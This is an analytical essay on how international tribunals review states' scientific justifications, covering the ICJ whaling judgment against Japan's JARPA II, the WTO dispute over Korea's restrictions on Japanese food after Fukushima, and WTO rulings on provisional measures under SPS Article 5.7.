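The numbers vary so much because slower declines take much larger samples to detect. The share of pregnant females in a sample will differ somewhat from the true share by chance, and a slow decline is hard to distinguish from this random variation. The variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Detecting a decline half as steep with the same confidence means halving the variation, which takes four times as many whales.

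If a study looking for a steady decline runs twice as long, it needs only about an eighth of the yearly sample. The total decline is twice as large, which cuts the yearly sample needed to about a quarter, and the researchers have twice as many yearly samples, which halves the size needed again. If n is the yearly sample size, b the yearly change and T the number of years, n is roughly proportional to 1/(b²T³).

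Japan's figures follow this rule fairly closely. Over six years, detecting a 1 per cent fall takes 4.6 times as many whales as detecting a 2 per cent fall, where the rule predicts four times. For a fall of 1.5 per cent, the six-year study needs 7.6 times as many whales a year as the twelve-year study, where the rule predicts eight. The longer study also kills fewer whales in total, about 1,040 compared with almost 4,000, but the researchers have to wait another six years for the answer.

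### Why the answer kept coming out near 850

For the pregnancy study, Japan's planners chose a six-year period and recommended sampling 663 to 1,617 whales a year, enough to detect a yearly fall of 1.5 to 1 per cent. They made similar choices for five other studies, including ones on blubber thickness, contaminants and the mixing of stocks. According to the plan, most calculations gave between 800 and 1,000 whales. Japan settled on 850, plus or minus 10 per cent, which it said would give reasonable accuracy on most subjects without harming the stock.

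Australia argued that Japan had started with 850 whales and worked backwards, choosing research periods and rates of change to produce that number. The judges said they could not decide whether one period or rate was scientifically better than another, but they asked why the planners' choices consistently led to about 850 whales when other choices would have led to far fewer. Japan had given some reasons for the study of age at maturity, but the Court found no comparable reasoning for the other five studies.

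Japan also changed its explanation for the six-year period. In its written case, it said it needed at least three sets of data from each research area, which the ships visited only every second season. At the hearings, Japan first linked the period to the Scientific Committee's six-yearly review of the programme. It then withdrew that explanation and said the period matched the review cycle of the Revised Management Procedure, the Commission's method for setting catch limits. The Court had no basis for calling six years unreasonable in itself, but found it problematic that Japan gave no reason in the plan and had not settled on one.

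The choice of period greatly affected how many whales the research required. Over twelve years, the pregnancy study would have needed 87 whales a year to detect a 1.5 per cent fall, or 213 to detect a 1 per cent fall. Both figures are well below the 400 or so a year that Japan was already killing under the previous programme, JARPA.

The Court did not raise a further difficulty. Pastene, Fujise and Hatanaka, of the institute that ran the programme, reported that researchers had combined data from JARPA and JARPA II to study trends in whale biology. If data from JARPA, which had already run for 18 years, could extend the new series, the study period would be much longer than six years and the yearly sample could be much smaller. The older data would help less in detecting a trend that had only just begun, but if that was Japan's aim, it should have said so in the plan.

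### Too few fin and humpback whales

Japan justified the larger minke catch by the need to study several species together, so its plans for fin and humpback whales were also relevant to the minke figure.

Japan proposed to kill 50 of each species a year, although it had calculated that it needed at least 131 of each to detect a particular change in the age at maturity. The planners did not say whether they had accepted less accuracy or decided to look for a larger change, and Japan did not explain this to the Court. By the rule above, annual samples of 50 would take about sixteen and a half years to detect the change that annual samples of 131 could detect in twelve.

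The planners chose a twelve-year research period for fin and humpback whales. They wrote that six years would have been preferable but would have required large samples. Japan planned to review the programme after six years, when it would have statistically useful results for minke whales but not for the other two species. The International Court of Justice doubted that anyone could meaningfully review a study of competition among the three species at that point.

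The judges also used these faults against the minke figure. If the programme could not achieve its aims for several species, those aims could not justify doubling the minke catch. Australia had sued because Japan was killing too many whales, but one of the clearest faults was that Japan planned to kill too few of two species for its own study. That fault was a good basis for a ruling by judges without scientific training, because they could find it by comparing Japan's target with its calculation.

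### Alternatives to killing and the hurried start

Both sides agreed that researchers cannot examine a whale's internal organs or stomach contents without killing it. The Court therefore accepted that some lethal research was reasonable. But it expected Japan to have considered whether tissue samples, satellite tags and other non-lethal methods could reduce the number of whales killed.

The Court gave three reasons for expecting Japan to have studied whether non-lethal methods were feasible. Japan accepted that it had to give due regard to International Whaling Commission resolutions calling for such an analysis. Japan also said that it killed no more whales than it considered necessary, which implied that it had worked out how many it needed to kill. Finally, Australia's experts described significant advances in non-lethal methods over the previous 20 years.

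When a judge asked for the analysis, Japan cited two documents. One was a one-page summary of a disagreement within the Scientific Committee in 1997, eight years before the JARPA II plan. The other was an unpublished paper from 2007, two years after JARPA II began, and it dealt with the programme's predecessor, JARPA. The paper described whale research as costly and lethal methods as "more desirable" because they could recover the cost, but it did not compare the costs of different methods. The JARPA II plan's section on the need for lethal methods was two short paragraphs long and cited no feasibility study. The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could achieve the programme's aims by killing fewer whales and doing more non-lethal sampling.

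The judges were also suspicious of Japan's decision to launch JARPA II before the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA. The Government of Japan's *Plan for the Second Phase of the Japanese Whale Research Program* defended the decision by citing the Committee's 1997 interim review and a meeting that Japan itself had called in January 2005. Japan told the Court that waiting for the final review would have left a gap of one or two years in the data.

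A gap can damage a long series of observations, so this was a reasonable argument for continuing some research, but it did not explain why Japan immediately doubled the catch. The first two years of JARPA II were a feasibility phase, and the Court asked why Japan could not have kept to JARPA's maximum of 440 minke whales then. Japan killed 853 in the first year. The need for continuity also suggested that the two programmes were studying much the same things, which weakened the claim that new aims required more whales. The judges said these weaknesses supported Australia's theory that Japan's priority was to keep whaling without a pause.

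### The gap between the plan and the catch

Japan reached its target for minke whales only in the first season. Its ships killed 505 and 551 in the next two seasons, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13. The average was about 450 a year. The ships killed only 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons, ten of them in the first year, and no humpbacks.

Japan had suspended the killing of humpbacks at the request of the Commission's chair. It blamed the low fin whale catch on sabotage by anti-whaling activists and on its main ship, which could not haul larger whales aboard. For minke whales, it blamed the activists and a fire on the ship in 2006–07. The Court thought sabotage could have reduced the minke catch in some seasons, but noted that the catch had already dropped to 505 and 551 before the incidents Japan described. Japan also gave no details of the fire damage or how long the ship was out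 of action. Australia blamed the low catches on falling demand for whale meat.

Japan argued that a smaller catch could still produce useful results if the research ran longer or the scientists accepted less accuracy. The International Court of Justice found that this cast further doubt on whether Japan had ever needed 850 whales. Japan had also said it could improve its ecosystem models using non-lethal data on fin and humpback whales. The Court answered that if non-lethal methods could improve the models, there was no strict scientific need to kill whales for that purpose.

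Japan's point about smaller catches was statistically sound. A study that needed 850 whales a year for six years could detect the same trend with 450 a year in about seven and a half years. Almost any study would still produce some results with half the planned data, so Japan's admission does not show that the original target was excessive. The admission weakened Japan's case more than it otherwise would have because Japan had never given a consistent reason for needing the answer in six years.

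Japan's failure to revise the plan is stronger evidence. Year after year, Japan issued permits for about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks, and justified all three numbers by saying it needed to study competition among the species. Researchers who had lost almost all their data on two of the three species would normally have to change their methods or their aims.

The Court gave less weight to the remaining elements. The programme had no end date, and the Court said a time frame with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate. It had also expected more evidence of cooperation with other institutions, given the programme's focus on the Antarctic ecosystem.

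Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from JARPA II, after killing about 3,600 minke whales. One paper used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's aims. Japan had also given three presentations at scientific meetings and submitted eight papers to the Scientific Committee, but six of those papers were voyage reports.

The Court described this output as limited. That was fair for a programme whose first six-year phase had ended in 2011, though research often takes years to publish. In 2017 the Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran the programme, issued a fuller list, *Scientific contribution from JARPA/JARPAII/NEWREP-A*, which also covers the programmes before and after JARPA II. A long list of publications would not by itself have justified the catch, since the question was whether the research required killing so many whales.

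### The ruling and the order

The Court found, by twelve votes to four, that the permits fell outside Article VIII. Japan had therefore breached the moratorium on commercial whaling in every year that it issued them. It had also breached the ban on factory ships and the rules of the Southern Ocean sanctuary in each season when it killed fin whales. The minke catch did not breach those two rules, because the factory-ship ban exempts minke whales and Japan had objected to the sanctuary's application to them.

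The court ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits and grant no more. Australia had also asked for an order forbidding any special permit whaling that was not for scientific research. The judges thought this unnecessary because the convention already imposes that duty on every party. They said they expected Japan to take account of their reasoning when considering future permits.

The order covered only JARPA II and left Japan free to design another programme. The Court had found that JARPA II's aims did not justify its catch numbers, so it had no basis for forbidding a programme with different aims and numbers. It did not rule on whether the earlier programme, JARPA, was lawful, although it compared the two at length.

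### What a missing explanation can prove

The Court acknowledged that a lack of transparency does not necessarily mean that a decision lacks scientific justification. Japan's planners might have had good reasons that they never wrote down. Yet the Court held that the permits were not for the purposes of scientific research. These positions were compatible because the Court expected Japan to explain its decision. If Japan did not show that the numbers were reasonable, the permits fell outside the exemption, whatever reasons the planners had.

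A single unexplained choice is weak evidence of what the planners were really doing, since researchers often pick a round number or a conventional level of accuracy. The evidence is stronger when several separate choices all lead to the same large total, and when a government with years to prepare its case still cannot explain them. Japan had good reason to produce the planners' working notes if they would have helped its case.

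Researchers can have an innocent reason for working backwards from a total. *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends* (Gerrodette, 1987) describes how to calculate the number of samples needed to detect a trend, or the chance of detecting one with a fixed number of samples. Scientists with a limited budget often do the second. If Japan's ships could handle about 850 whales, its planners might sensibly have asked what they could learn from that many.

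But a budget normally keeps a sample small, because each extra observation costs money. In JARPA II, each extra whale also brought in money from the sale of its meat. The convention allows such sales, but under the Court's test they cannot justify killing extra whales. If the total of 850 was set by the need for income, choosing sample sizes to fit that total would not give it a scientific basis.

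In October 2012, the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the programme was "necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". The Court used this statement to reject Japan's argument that research whaling differs from commercial whaling because it also takes species of little commercial value. Nearly all the whales killed under JARPA II were minke whales, whose meat was prized. The Court did not treat the statement as proof of Japan's purpose, because its test did not depend on what individual officials wanted.

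Judge Bennouna, one of the four dissenters, thought the majority had relied "essentially on queries, doubts and suspicions" (Gogarty and Lawrence 2017, *The ICJ Whaling Case*). That criticism fits the Court's inferences from the launch date and the low catches, which depend on suspicion about Japan's motives, but not the shortfall in the fin and humpback samples, which was evident from Japan's own figures. Judge Yusuf, another dissenter, believed the judgment implied bad faith without saying so. The result did not require a finding of bad faith, because a government can sincerely believe in a badly designed study. But the majority came close to one when it said the evidence added force to Australia's claim that Japan had set the minke target for non-scientific reasons.

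Two judges in the majority put less weight on suspicion in describing the case. According to *ICJ Halts Antarctic Whaling* (Payne, 2015), Judge Keith saw the Court's task as checking whether the evidence showed coherent scientific reasoning behind the programme's central features. Judge Xue accepted that JARPA II was a programme for scientific research, but found a breach because permits on such a scale might undermine the moratorium. Her approach would have avoided any inference from missing explanations, but it would have required the Court to decide how much research whaling was compatible with the moratorium, and the convention sets no such limit.

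### Whether a better-written plan could have passed

If Japan lost because it failed to explain its numbers, it might have won by explaining the same numbers better. The table lists the main faults and what Japan would have had to do about each.

| Fault | What would have answered it | Would better writing be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No reason for most of the rates of change the planners chose | Explain why detecting a smaller change was worth the extra deaths | Yes, if a good reason existed |
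| Shifting reasons for the six-year period | Give one reason in the plan and keep to it | Probably |
| 50 fin and humpback whales where the calculation gave 131 | Kill more, or accept less precise results and show that they would still serve the aims | Only if less precise results were good enough |
| No study of non-lethal methods | Carry out the study and use its results | No |
| Ships that could not take a random sample of fin whales | Use different ships and a different research area, or drop the fin whale study | No |
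| Catches far below target for years | Revise the targets or the aims | No |

Japan could therefore have solved part of the problem with better writing. It might have argued, for example, that a fall of 1.5 per cent a year in the pregnancy rate would change the safe catch limit while a smaller fall would not. The judges might well have accepted this, since they had said they would not second-guess individual scientific judgments. But a serious study of non-lethal methods might have shown that Japan needed fewer whales, and Japan would still have had to revise its plan because its catches were low.

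Japan could have made the programme more consistent by raising the fin and humpback samples to 131 each, which would have meant killing 1,112 whales a year instead of 950. The Court's test is whether the killing fits the programme's aims, so a government can sometimes, perversely, satisfy it by killing more. Japan could also have dropped the two species, but it would then have lost its main argument for doubling the minke catch.

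Japan answered the criticisms one by one when it proposed its next programme. NAMMCO's *Proposed plan for the new scientific whale research program in the Antarctic* (2022) describes a backup plan for seasons when sabotage or bad weather reduces the catch, which includes changing the research and analysing the data in other ways.

### Letting the government choose the aims

Gogarty and Lawrence, two law lecturers at the University of Tasmania, think the Court should have defined scientific research. They call its test circular because the judges decided whether killing was for the purposes of something they had not defined. They also argue that the test lets a government set the limits of its own obligation. A country could say it was killing whales to study how eating their meat affects public health, and the programme would apparently pass as long as its methods suited that aim.

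The Court's test gives some protection against this, because a health study would still need a justified number of whales and the planners would have to consider other ways of getting the data. But the sample-size table shows a subtler way around the test. A government that wanted to kill 1,600 whales a year could state that its aim was to detect a 1 per cent yearly fall in the pregnancy rate within six years, and the number would follow from that aim. The Court asked Japan to justify such choices because Japan had presented them as ways of pursuing broader aims. If a government made the precision itself the aim, judges who refused to assess the merit of aims would have difficulty objecting.

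A definition might not close this gap. Even under Mangel's criteria, a plan to detect a 1 per cent fall could have a clear question, use sound statistics and pass peer review. His requirement to kill whales only as a last resort would help more, but the Court found no such requirement in the treaty. Judges would probably do better to ask what decision depends on the extra precision, and whether a cheaper or less harmful study would lead to the same decision. That would require them to assess the value of the research slightly more than this Court was willing to.

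Gogarty and Lawrence also say that the test works only once a programme has produced several years of data. This overstates the problem. A court could have found most of the important faults in 2005 by reading the plan, including the unexplained choices, the inadequate fin and humpback samples, the mismatched periods and the missing study of non-lethal methods. Only the low catches and the limited output took years to emerge. A government designing a new programme can learn from the judgment what it should explain, but the judges did not say how much weight each of the seven elements carries or how many faults would be too many.

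The test's most prominent defenders had worked for Australia, which won the case. The Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling* quotes Nick Gales, one of Australia's expert witnesses, as saying that "Japan couldn't defend why they were taking up to 850 minke whales". He thought the test of reasonableness had let the Court avoid disputes about scientific opinion and policy. In September 2014, Gales, Mangel and William de la Mare, a scientist who had advised Australia's legal team, published an article in *Science* urging the Whaling Commission to follow the Court's reasoning when it reviewed future research proposals (Yirka, 2014, *Marine experts suggest IWC learn from ICJ ruling when reviewing whale research*).

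Mangel (2016) gave a longer account in *Whales, science, and scientific whaling in the International Court of Justice*. He disclosed that he had a consulting agreement with the Australian government during the case, and added that the government did not tell him its legal strategy. He defended the Court's approach even though it had rejected his definition of scientific research. He pointed out that about 40 international environmental agreements mention scientific research without defining it, so a method that needs no definition could be useful elsewhere. By the end of the hearings, he wrote, the judges themselves were asking about sample sizes and testable hypotheses. He concluded that judges can learn to assess scientific reasoning instead of simply deferring to experts.

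Under the ruling, a government must consider the Commission's non-binding recommendations on lethal methods and be able to show that it did, but it may still decide to kill whales when other methods exist. Mangel also argued that the ruling had in effect made these recommendations binding, because Japan now had to respond to them, but that goes a little too far.

Mangel's confidence in judges is easier to share in a case like this one, where they could compare Japan's targets with its own calculations and its plan with its actual catches. He accepted that some disputes are too technical for judges to assess this way, and that a court may then need its own scientific advisers. If Japan's plan had been consistent, and the two sides had disagreed only about whether a whale's earplugs reliably show its age, the Court's method would have given the judges very little basis for a decision.

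## Judging a safety level that combines a number with a judgment

In the whaling case, the ICJ accepted Japan's research aims and asked only whether the killing served them. Similarly, WTO panels accept the appropriate level of protection a government has chosen and review the measure it uses to reach that level.

A panel can review a government's measure only if it knows what the government is trying to achieve. South Korea restricted Japanese food after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, and described its level of protection as a number and two aims without numbers. The panel tested Japan's proposed alternative mainly against the number, and the dispute ended without a ruling on whether the restrictions were stricter than necessary.

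### Why a government has to state its level

Under Article 5.6, the complaining government has to propose a less restrictive alternative. The panel then compares the protection the alternative would give with the protection the other government wants.

Panels must decide for themselves whether a less restrictive measure would work, which gives them more freedom than they have when reviewing a risk assessment under Article 5.1. In the Australian apples dispute, the Appellate Body told panels not to hold back for fear of conducting a de novo review. The alternative measure serves only as a comparison, so a government that loses may replace its own measure with something other than that alternative.

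The main ruling on how clearly a government must state its safety level is *Australia–Salmon* (1998), which the WTO Appellate Body restated in *Korea* (2019). A government may express its level in words, but not so vaguely that a panel cannot apply Article 5.6. If the government does not state its level precisely enough, the panel may infer it from the measure.

If a panel infers a government's safety level from the measure alone, its review can become pointless. A complete ban might suggest that the government accepts no risk, and then no alternative that let in any of the product could meet that level. But if the panel relied only on what the government said during the dispute, the government could redefine its level to suit its defence. In a later dispute over India's agricultural import restrictions, the Appellate Body told panels to consider all the evidence. It said they should normally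 give weight to the government's own statement of its level, especially if that statement was precise, consistent and made before the government adopted the measure.

A safety level expressed in words can meet this standard. Australia accepted only a "very low" risk from imported apples, and its scoring table showed which combinations of likelihood and damage counted as "very low".

### Korea's restrictions on Japanese food

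The WTO Panel's report, *Korea* (2018), describes three rounds of restrictions:

- In May 2011, Korea required extra tests for strontium, plutonium and other radioactive substances if inspectors found caesium in Japanese food other than fish and livestock products.
- In 2012, it banned Alaska pollock from Fukushima and Pacific cod from five prefectures, following Japan's own restrictions.
- In September 2013, after news of undisclosed leaks from the plant, it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures and extended the extra tests to fish and livestock products from all of Japan.

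Two of the eight prefectures have no coast, but the ban also covered fish processed or packed there.

The extra tests kept out food that might have passed them. Korea told the panel that the tests took two weeks, but one of its ministries had earlier said they took more than six. Fresh fish would probably spoil in either case. None of the shipments that Korea referred for the extra tests went through them. Instead, the exporters took the shipments back or the food was destroyed.

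Japan challenged the extra tests and the bans on 28 fishery products. It did not object to Korea's routine caesium test on every consignment, or to the limit of 100 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram of most foods. Japan argued that the routine test was enough on its own.

### The three parts of Korea's level

Korea told the panel that it wanted to keep radioactivity in food "at levels that exist in the ordinary environment", meaning the levels found when there has been no major nuclear accident. It also wanted contamination to be "as low as reasonably achievable" and below 1 millisievert a year. A millisievert measures a radiation dose by its potential to cause harm.

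The second aim, to keep reducing exposure as far as economic and social factors reasonably allow, is a standard principle of radiation protection. Regulators follow it because they generally assume that no dose is completely safe and that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose. On this assumption, reducing a dose already below the ceiling still prevents some harm. One of the panel's experts put the risk of fatal cancer from 1 millisievert a year at about 3 in 100,000 per year.

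The first aim was less clear. Korea counted fallout from nuclear weapons as part of the ordinary environment, but did not explain how it treated the Chernobyl accident. The panel's experts did not know Korea's definition, but they knew a similar principle, that contaminated food should not add significantly to the radiation dose people already receive from their surroundings. That dose averages about 3 millisieverts a year worldwide.

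Korea had also described its level differently before the case. In September 2014, it told Japan that its level was based on the standards of the Codex Commission, which use the same ceiling of 1 millisievert. Korea's food code endorsed the principle of keeping contamination as low as reasonably achievable, but the WTO Panel received no evidence that the full three-part level had existed before the dispute.

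### Calculating the dose

The dose from each radioactive substance in food is the number of becquerels per kilogram, multiplied by the kilograms eaten in a year and by the dose per becquerel. For example, one expert calculated that a person who ate 100 kilograms of food a year at Korea's caesium limit would receive 0.19 millisieverts from caesium. That person would take in 10,000 becquerels, so the calculation implies a dose of 0.000019 millisieverts per becquerel.

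Japan's estimate had to cover the whole diet and the other substances. Japan assumed that half of all food was contaminated at the limit, and that caesium caused 88 per cent of the dose from most foods. The table applies these assumptions to the average Korean diet in the panel's report, using the expert's figure for the dose per becquerel. For simplicity, it treats all food and drink alike.

| Step | Result |
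|---|---|
| Food and drink per person, at 1,435.5 grams a day | 524 kg a year |
| Half of it contaminated at the limit | 262 kg |
| Caesium taken in, at 100 becquerels per kilogram | 26,200 becquerels |
| Dose from caesium | 0.50 millisieverts |
| Dose including other substances | 0.57 millisieverts |

Japan assumed that the other substances caused half of the dose from seafood, but Koreans eat only about 49 grams of seafood a day, so that assumption adds just 0.01 millisieverts to the total. Japan's own estimate of the maximum dose was higher, at 0.8 millisieverts, or 0.94 in the worst case, but both figures are below the ceiling.

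The estimate depended on caesium being a reliable guide to the other substances. The plant had released far more caesium than strontium or plutonium. Japan's experts predicted that a fish at the caesium limit would contain less than 1 becquerel of strontium per kilogram. The Codex guideline allows 100. The panel's experts agreed that food within the caesium limit would also meet the guidelines for the other substances.

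Actual exposure would be much lower than these estimates. In the six months before the panel began work in September 2015, most Japanese food contained no more than 25 becquerels of caesium per kilogram. Before the accident, Japanese food made up only 0.37 per cent of the Korean market. One expert put the maximum expected dose at 0.0037 millisieverts a year, apparently by multiplying the ceiling by that share.

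The panel concluded that the caesium test would keep exposure below 1 millisievert, "and likely significantly lower", even if Koreans ate only Japanese food. It did not fault Korea for adopting the 2011 tests or the 2012 bans, because the early data were too weak to show that the caesium test would have been enough. But it found that the 2013 measures were too strict from the start, except for the ban on Pacific cod from two prefectures where Japan still restricted it. It also found that all the challenged restrictions were stricter than necessary by September 2015.

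### Why the Appellate Body reversed the panel

The panel accepted all three parts of Korea's safety level, but then said that Japan would meet its burden of proof by showing that the alternative kept exposure below 1 millisievert. In April 2019, the WTO Appellate Body held that this in effect subordinated the other two parts to the numerical limit.

The panel had some grounds for this approach. Korea's general food limits were meant to keep total exposure below the ceiling, and the international bodies that developed the ceiling had considered what was reasonably achievable. But the panel never clearly found that any measure meeting the ceiling would also meet Korea's other two aims. Its finding that exposure would be "significantly lower" than the ceiling did not establish this, because a dose of 0.5 millisieverts, though well below the ceiling, may still be higher than necessary.

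The judges said that the panel could have either tested the caesium limit against all three parts or found, with reasons, that some parts did not belong to Korea's level (for example, because they were too vague to apply), but it had done neither.

The judges did not decide whether Korea's restrictions were stricter than necessary, or whether its safety level amounted to exposure below 1 millisievert. They also reversed the panel's finding of discrimination, because the panel had compared contamination in food without properly considering conditions in the exporting countries, such as the greater potential for contamination near the plant.

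Korea lost only on how it had published the measures. For example, its press release announced a ban on "all fishery products", but the ban also covered goods not normally classed as fishery products. Korea had to correct these faults, but no remaining finding required it to lift the bans or drop the extra tests.

Japan complained that the ruling had failed to resolve the dispute. In the *Statement by Japan* (2019), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it blamed the reversal on "technical faults" in the panel's reasoning and said the panel's findings on the safety of Japanese food were undisputed. The judges did describe the findings on contamination and exposure as unchallenged. But Korea had also complained about the panel's treatment of evidence and its choice of two experts, and the judges left those complaints undecided. Also, no one could settle the case from the figures without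 first deciding what Korea's other two aims required.

### Protection for qualitative aims, or a way to avoid review

The ruling can be read as protecting safety aims that are hard to measure. In radiation protection, a ceiling is the most exposure a regulator will tolerate, and the regulator is still expected to reduce doses below it. If a panel treats the ceiling as the whole aim, it gives the government a weaker level of protection than the government chose. The 2019 Korean study *방사능 관련 일본산 수산물 수입 분쟁에 관한 SPS 협정 분석* agrees with the outcome and calls for more attention to regional conditions and qualitative aspects of protection.

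On a less favourable reading, the ruling shows governments how to avoid review, because almost any regulator could add "as low as reasonably achievable" to a numerical limit. Korea cited a description of this principle as "an obligation of means, and not an obligation of results". A complainant can show that a test keeps exposure below a certain dose, but it is much harder to show that the test satisfies a process with no fixed end point. The complainant also carries the burden of proof, although only the other government knows how it would apply the process.

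Korea's treatment of other imports adds to this suspicion. It applied the same caesium limit to most food from every country, but at the border it required tests for strontium and plutonium only on Japanese products. It is difficult to see why traces of caesium in Japanese food should lead to extra tests when Korea accepted up to 100 becquerels per kilogram in food from elsewhere. The tests would make more sense if the caesium were a sign of something more dangerous, but the panel's evidence suggested that it was not.

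The first reading is closer to what the WTO Appellate Body wrote, since a panel may still reject an aim as too vague if it explains why. But in practice the ruling helped Korea avoid review, because the panel's mistake left Korea's restrictions in place.

The panel probably had enough evidence to address the other two aims. Korea said that its people already received about 0.35 millisieverts a year from food, so an extra 0.0037 would increase that by about 1 per cent. The panel could have asked whether such an increase was a meaningful departure from the ordinary environment. It could also have asked whether the extra tests for strontium and plutonium would reduce exposure at all, given how little of either the food contained.

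The bans are harder to judge, because a ban on Japanese fish will always reduce exposure from that fish more than a test will. WTO law sets no minimum size for a risk, so Korea could have chosen to avoid even this tiny dose. But Korea had chosen a level that was "reasonably" achievable, which calls for some comparison between the dose avoided and the burden of avoiding it, and the panel never made that comparison.

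### Drafting a level that a tribunal can apply

Korea could have prevented much of the dispute by explaining, before it imposed the restrictions, how the three parts of its safety level related to each other. If the two qualitative aims were only its reasons for choosing 1 millisievert, it could have said that any measure meeting that ceiling was sufficient. If the aims required more than that, it needed to say how much more.

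For example, Korea could have defined the ordinary environment as the average dose from food in 2010, the year before the accident, and allowed imports to add no more than 0.01 millisieverts a year (an invented figure). The panel could then have compared the expected dose, 0.0037 millisieverts, with that limit. Korea could have chosen a stricter limit, but a very strict one would have been hard to reconcile with its general caesium limit, and Article 5.5 forbids arbitrary differences in protection that result in discrimination.

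A government that does not want a second number can define a procedure instead. It could require its food agency to list the available controls, estimate each one's cost and the dose it would prevent, and explain why the agency rejected any cheaper option. A panel could check whether the complainant's alternative would satisfy that procedure. This leaves the regulator more room for judgment than a fixed number, but it creates a record that a challenger can attack. Treaty drafters would face the same choice if they combined numerical conditions for resuming AI training with a broader requirement that the training be safe.

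## Deciding when the evidence is too thin: provisional measures and precaution

Governments often have to act while the data are still weak, as Korea did when it first restricted Japanese food in 2011. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement lets them adopt a provisional measure, but only while the evidence is insufficient and they are trying to improve it.

### The four conditions

The WTO's appeal judges first explained Article 5.7 in Japan–Agricultural Products II. Japan banned eight kinds of fruit and nuts that might carry the codling moth. It lifted the ban when an exporting country showed that a treatment, typically fumigation and cold storage, killed the insect. The exporter then had to run further tests for each additional variety of the same fruit. Japan argued that it had enough evidence to require these tests and that, if the evidence was insufficient, the requirement was a provisional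 measure. The United States replied that a 48-year-old requirement could hardly be provisional (Lang 2008, *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*).

In its 1999 report on the appeal, the WTO Appellate Body found four conditions in the article:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the available pertinent information.
3. The government seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective risk assessment.
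4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A measure that fails any one of these requirements loses the protection of Article 5.7. Japan argued that meeting the first two was enough, but the judges saw no basis for this in the text.

Japan failed the third and fourth conditions. The treaty does not prescribe how a government should do its research or what results it must achieve, but the information it seeks must be relevant to the risk in question. Japan's studies did not address whether the treatment worked differently on different varieties. The length of a reasonable period depends partly on how hard the information is to get. The panel had found that Japan could get it relatively easily, so Japan had taken too long, even though its duty to review the requirement began only in January 1995.

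One of the panel's experts, Dr Ducom, thought that neither side had a scientific basis for its position. Japan relied on a few experiments that showed differences between varieties, although many others showed none. The United States assumed that a treatment proven on some varieties would work on all others, including ones growers had not yet developed. Ducom thought it unfortunate that nobody had set up a research programme to study the question. The third condition is meant for gaps like this one, which a government can close with ordinary experiments.

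In 2008, the WTO Appellate Body added that a government needs some evidence that a risk may exist, and that its measure must have a rational and objective relationship to that evidence. The government should be able to identify the gaps in the science and the steps it will take to fill them, but it does not have to guarantee results. In an emergency, the judges would take the urgency into account when assessing these efforts.

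### Insufficient evidence and scientific uncertainty

In Japan–Apples, Japan again used Article 5.7 as a fallback. Scientists had tried several times to trace how fire blight spread across oceans, but they still did not know. Japan distinguished the "new uncertainty" that comes with a newly identified risk from the "unresolved uncertainty" that remains after long study. It argued that Article 5.7 covered both, and that fire blight was a case of unresolved uncertainty.

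The panel had found a great deal of evidence, from 200 years of studies and practical experience, about how the bacteria might spread from an American orchard to a Japanese one. Mature apples without symptoms were unlikely to be infected. They very rarely carried the bacteria on their skin, and the evidence did not support the idea that they carried them inside. Unripe apples could be infected, and bacteria in infected fruit could survive storage and shipping. But to start an outbreak, the bacteria would have to get from an imported apple to a host plant. The panel considered this unlikely, and no experiment had shown it happening.

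The WTO Appellate Body rejected Japan's argument in 2003, holding that insufficient evidence triggers Article 5.7 but scientific uncertainty does not. Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, "in quantitative or qualitative terms". In this case, an assessor could evaluate how likely American apples were to bring in fire blight without knowing how the disease had crossed oceans before.

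The judges accepted that Article 5.7 can apply when extensive research has not produced reliable results, which covers some of what Japan called unresolved uncertainty. The test is whether an assessor can include the uncertainty in the result or has no basis for reaching one. Dr Guttenplan, an expert in the later hormones dispute, gave an example of the first situation when he said that scientists could not yet set an accurate acceptable daily intake for the hormone trenbolone but could still assess its risk less accurately. The rulings do not specify how inaccurate an assessment can be before it stops being "adequate", so panels have to decide this case by case.

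### National bans on approved crops

EC–Biotech (2006) raised the question of whether evidence can be insufficient when a risk assessment already exists. Six European countries had used a safeguard provision in European law to ban genetically modified products that the European Communities had approved. The European Communities had to defend the bans at the WTO, although their own regulators had assessed the products and found them safe.

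One of Austria's bans covered MON 810, a type of maize that produces a toxin against insects. To justify the ban, Austria cited new studies suggesting that the toxin might harm other species and that insects might become resistant to it. The panel found that Austria had pointed to possible risks without evaluating how likely they were, so its document was not a risk assessment.

The European Communities also relied on Article 5.7, arguing that other scientists had raised legitimate doubts about the original assessments, but this failed too. According to Lang, the panel treated a completed assessment as creating at least a presumption that the evidence was sufficient. The bans therefore had to satisfy the ordinary rules, and all of them breached Articles 5.1 and 2.2, according to a WTO summary reproduced in the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006).

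As a result, a cautious government's doubts may be too undeveloped to count as a risk assessment, while the assessment it doubts counts as proof that the evidence is sufficient. Austria could still have used the new studies to write its own assessment. Lang notes that the panel's comments suggest a shorter review of the existing assessment might have been enough.

The presumption is harder to defend if the first assessment was poor. A completed assessment shows that its authors thought they had enough evidence, but they may have been wrong. The European Communities did not appeal, so the Appellate Body considered the issue only two years later, in the sanctions dispute over hormones.

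### The "critical mass" test

In the original hormones dispute, the European Communities argued that they had enough evidence for a risk assessment. After losing, they argued that they did not have enough for five of the six hormones, and made the ban on those five provisional.

In the sanctions dispute, the panel concluded that the evidence on all five hormones had once been sufficient, because JECFA, the UN's expert committee on food additives, had assessed them all and the Codex Commission had set standards for four. To show that the evidence was no longer sufficient, the panel said, the European Communities needed a "critical mass" of new evidence that called into question "the fundamental precepts of previous knowledge". The panel examined the gaps that the European Communities had identified, such as the effects on children and the long delay before cancers appear, and found that none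 met this test.

Before the appeal, Lang objected that new evidence could cast real doubt on a risk assessment without overturning the basic science. He also noted that the panel had ruled against the permanent ban on oestradiol-17β partly because the evidence did not establish a causal link, and had then ruled against the provisional ban because the evidence was not insufficient. These findings concerned different hormones, so they did not contradict each other, but they show how a government might lose under both articles.

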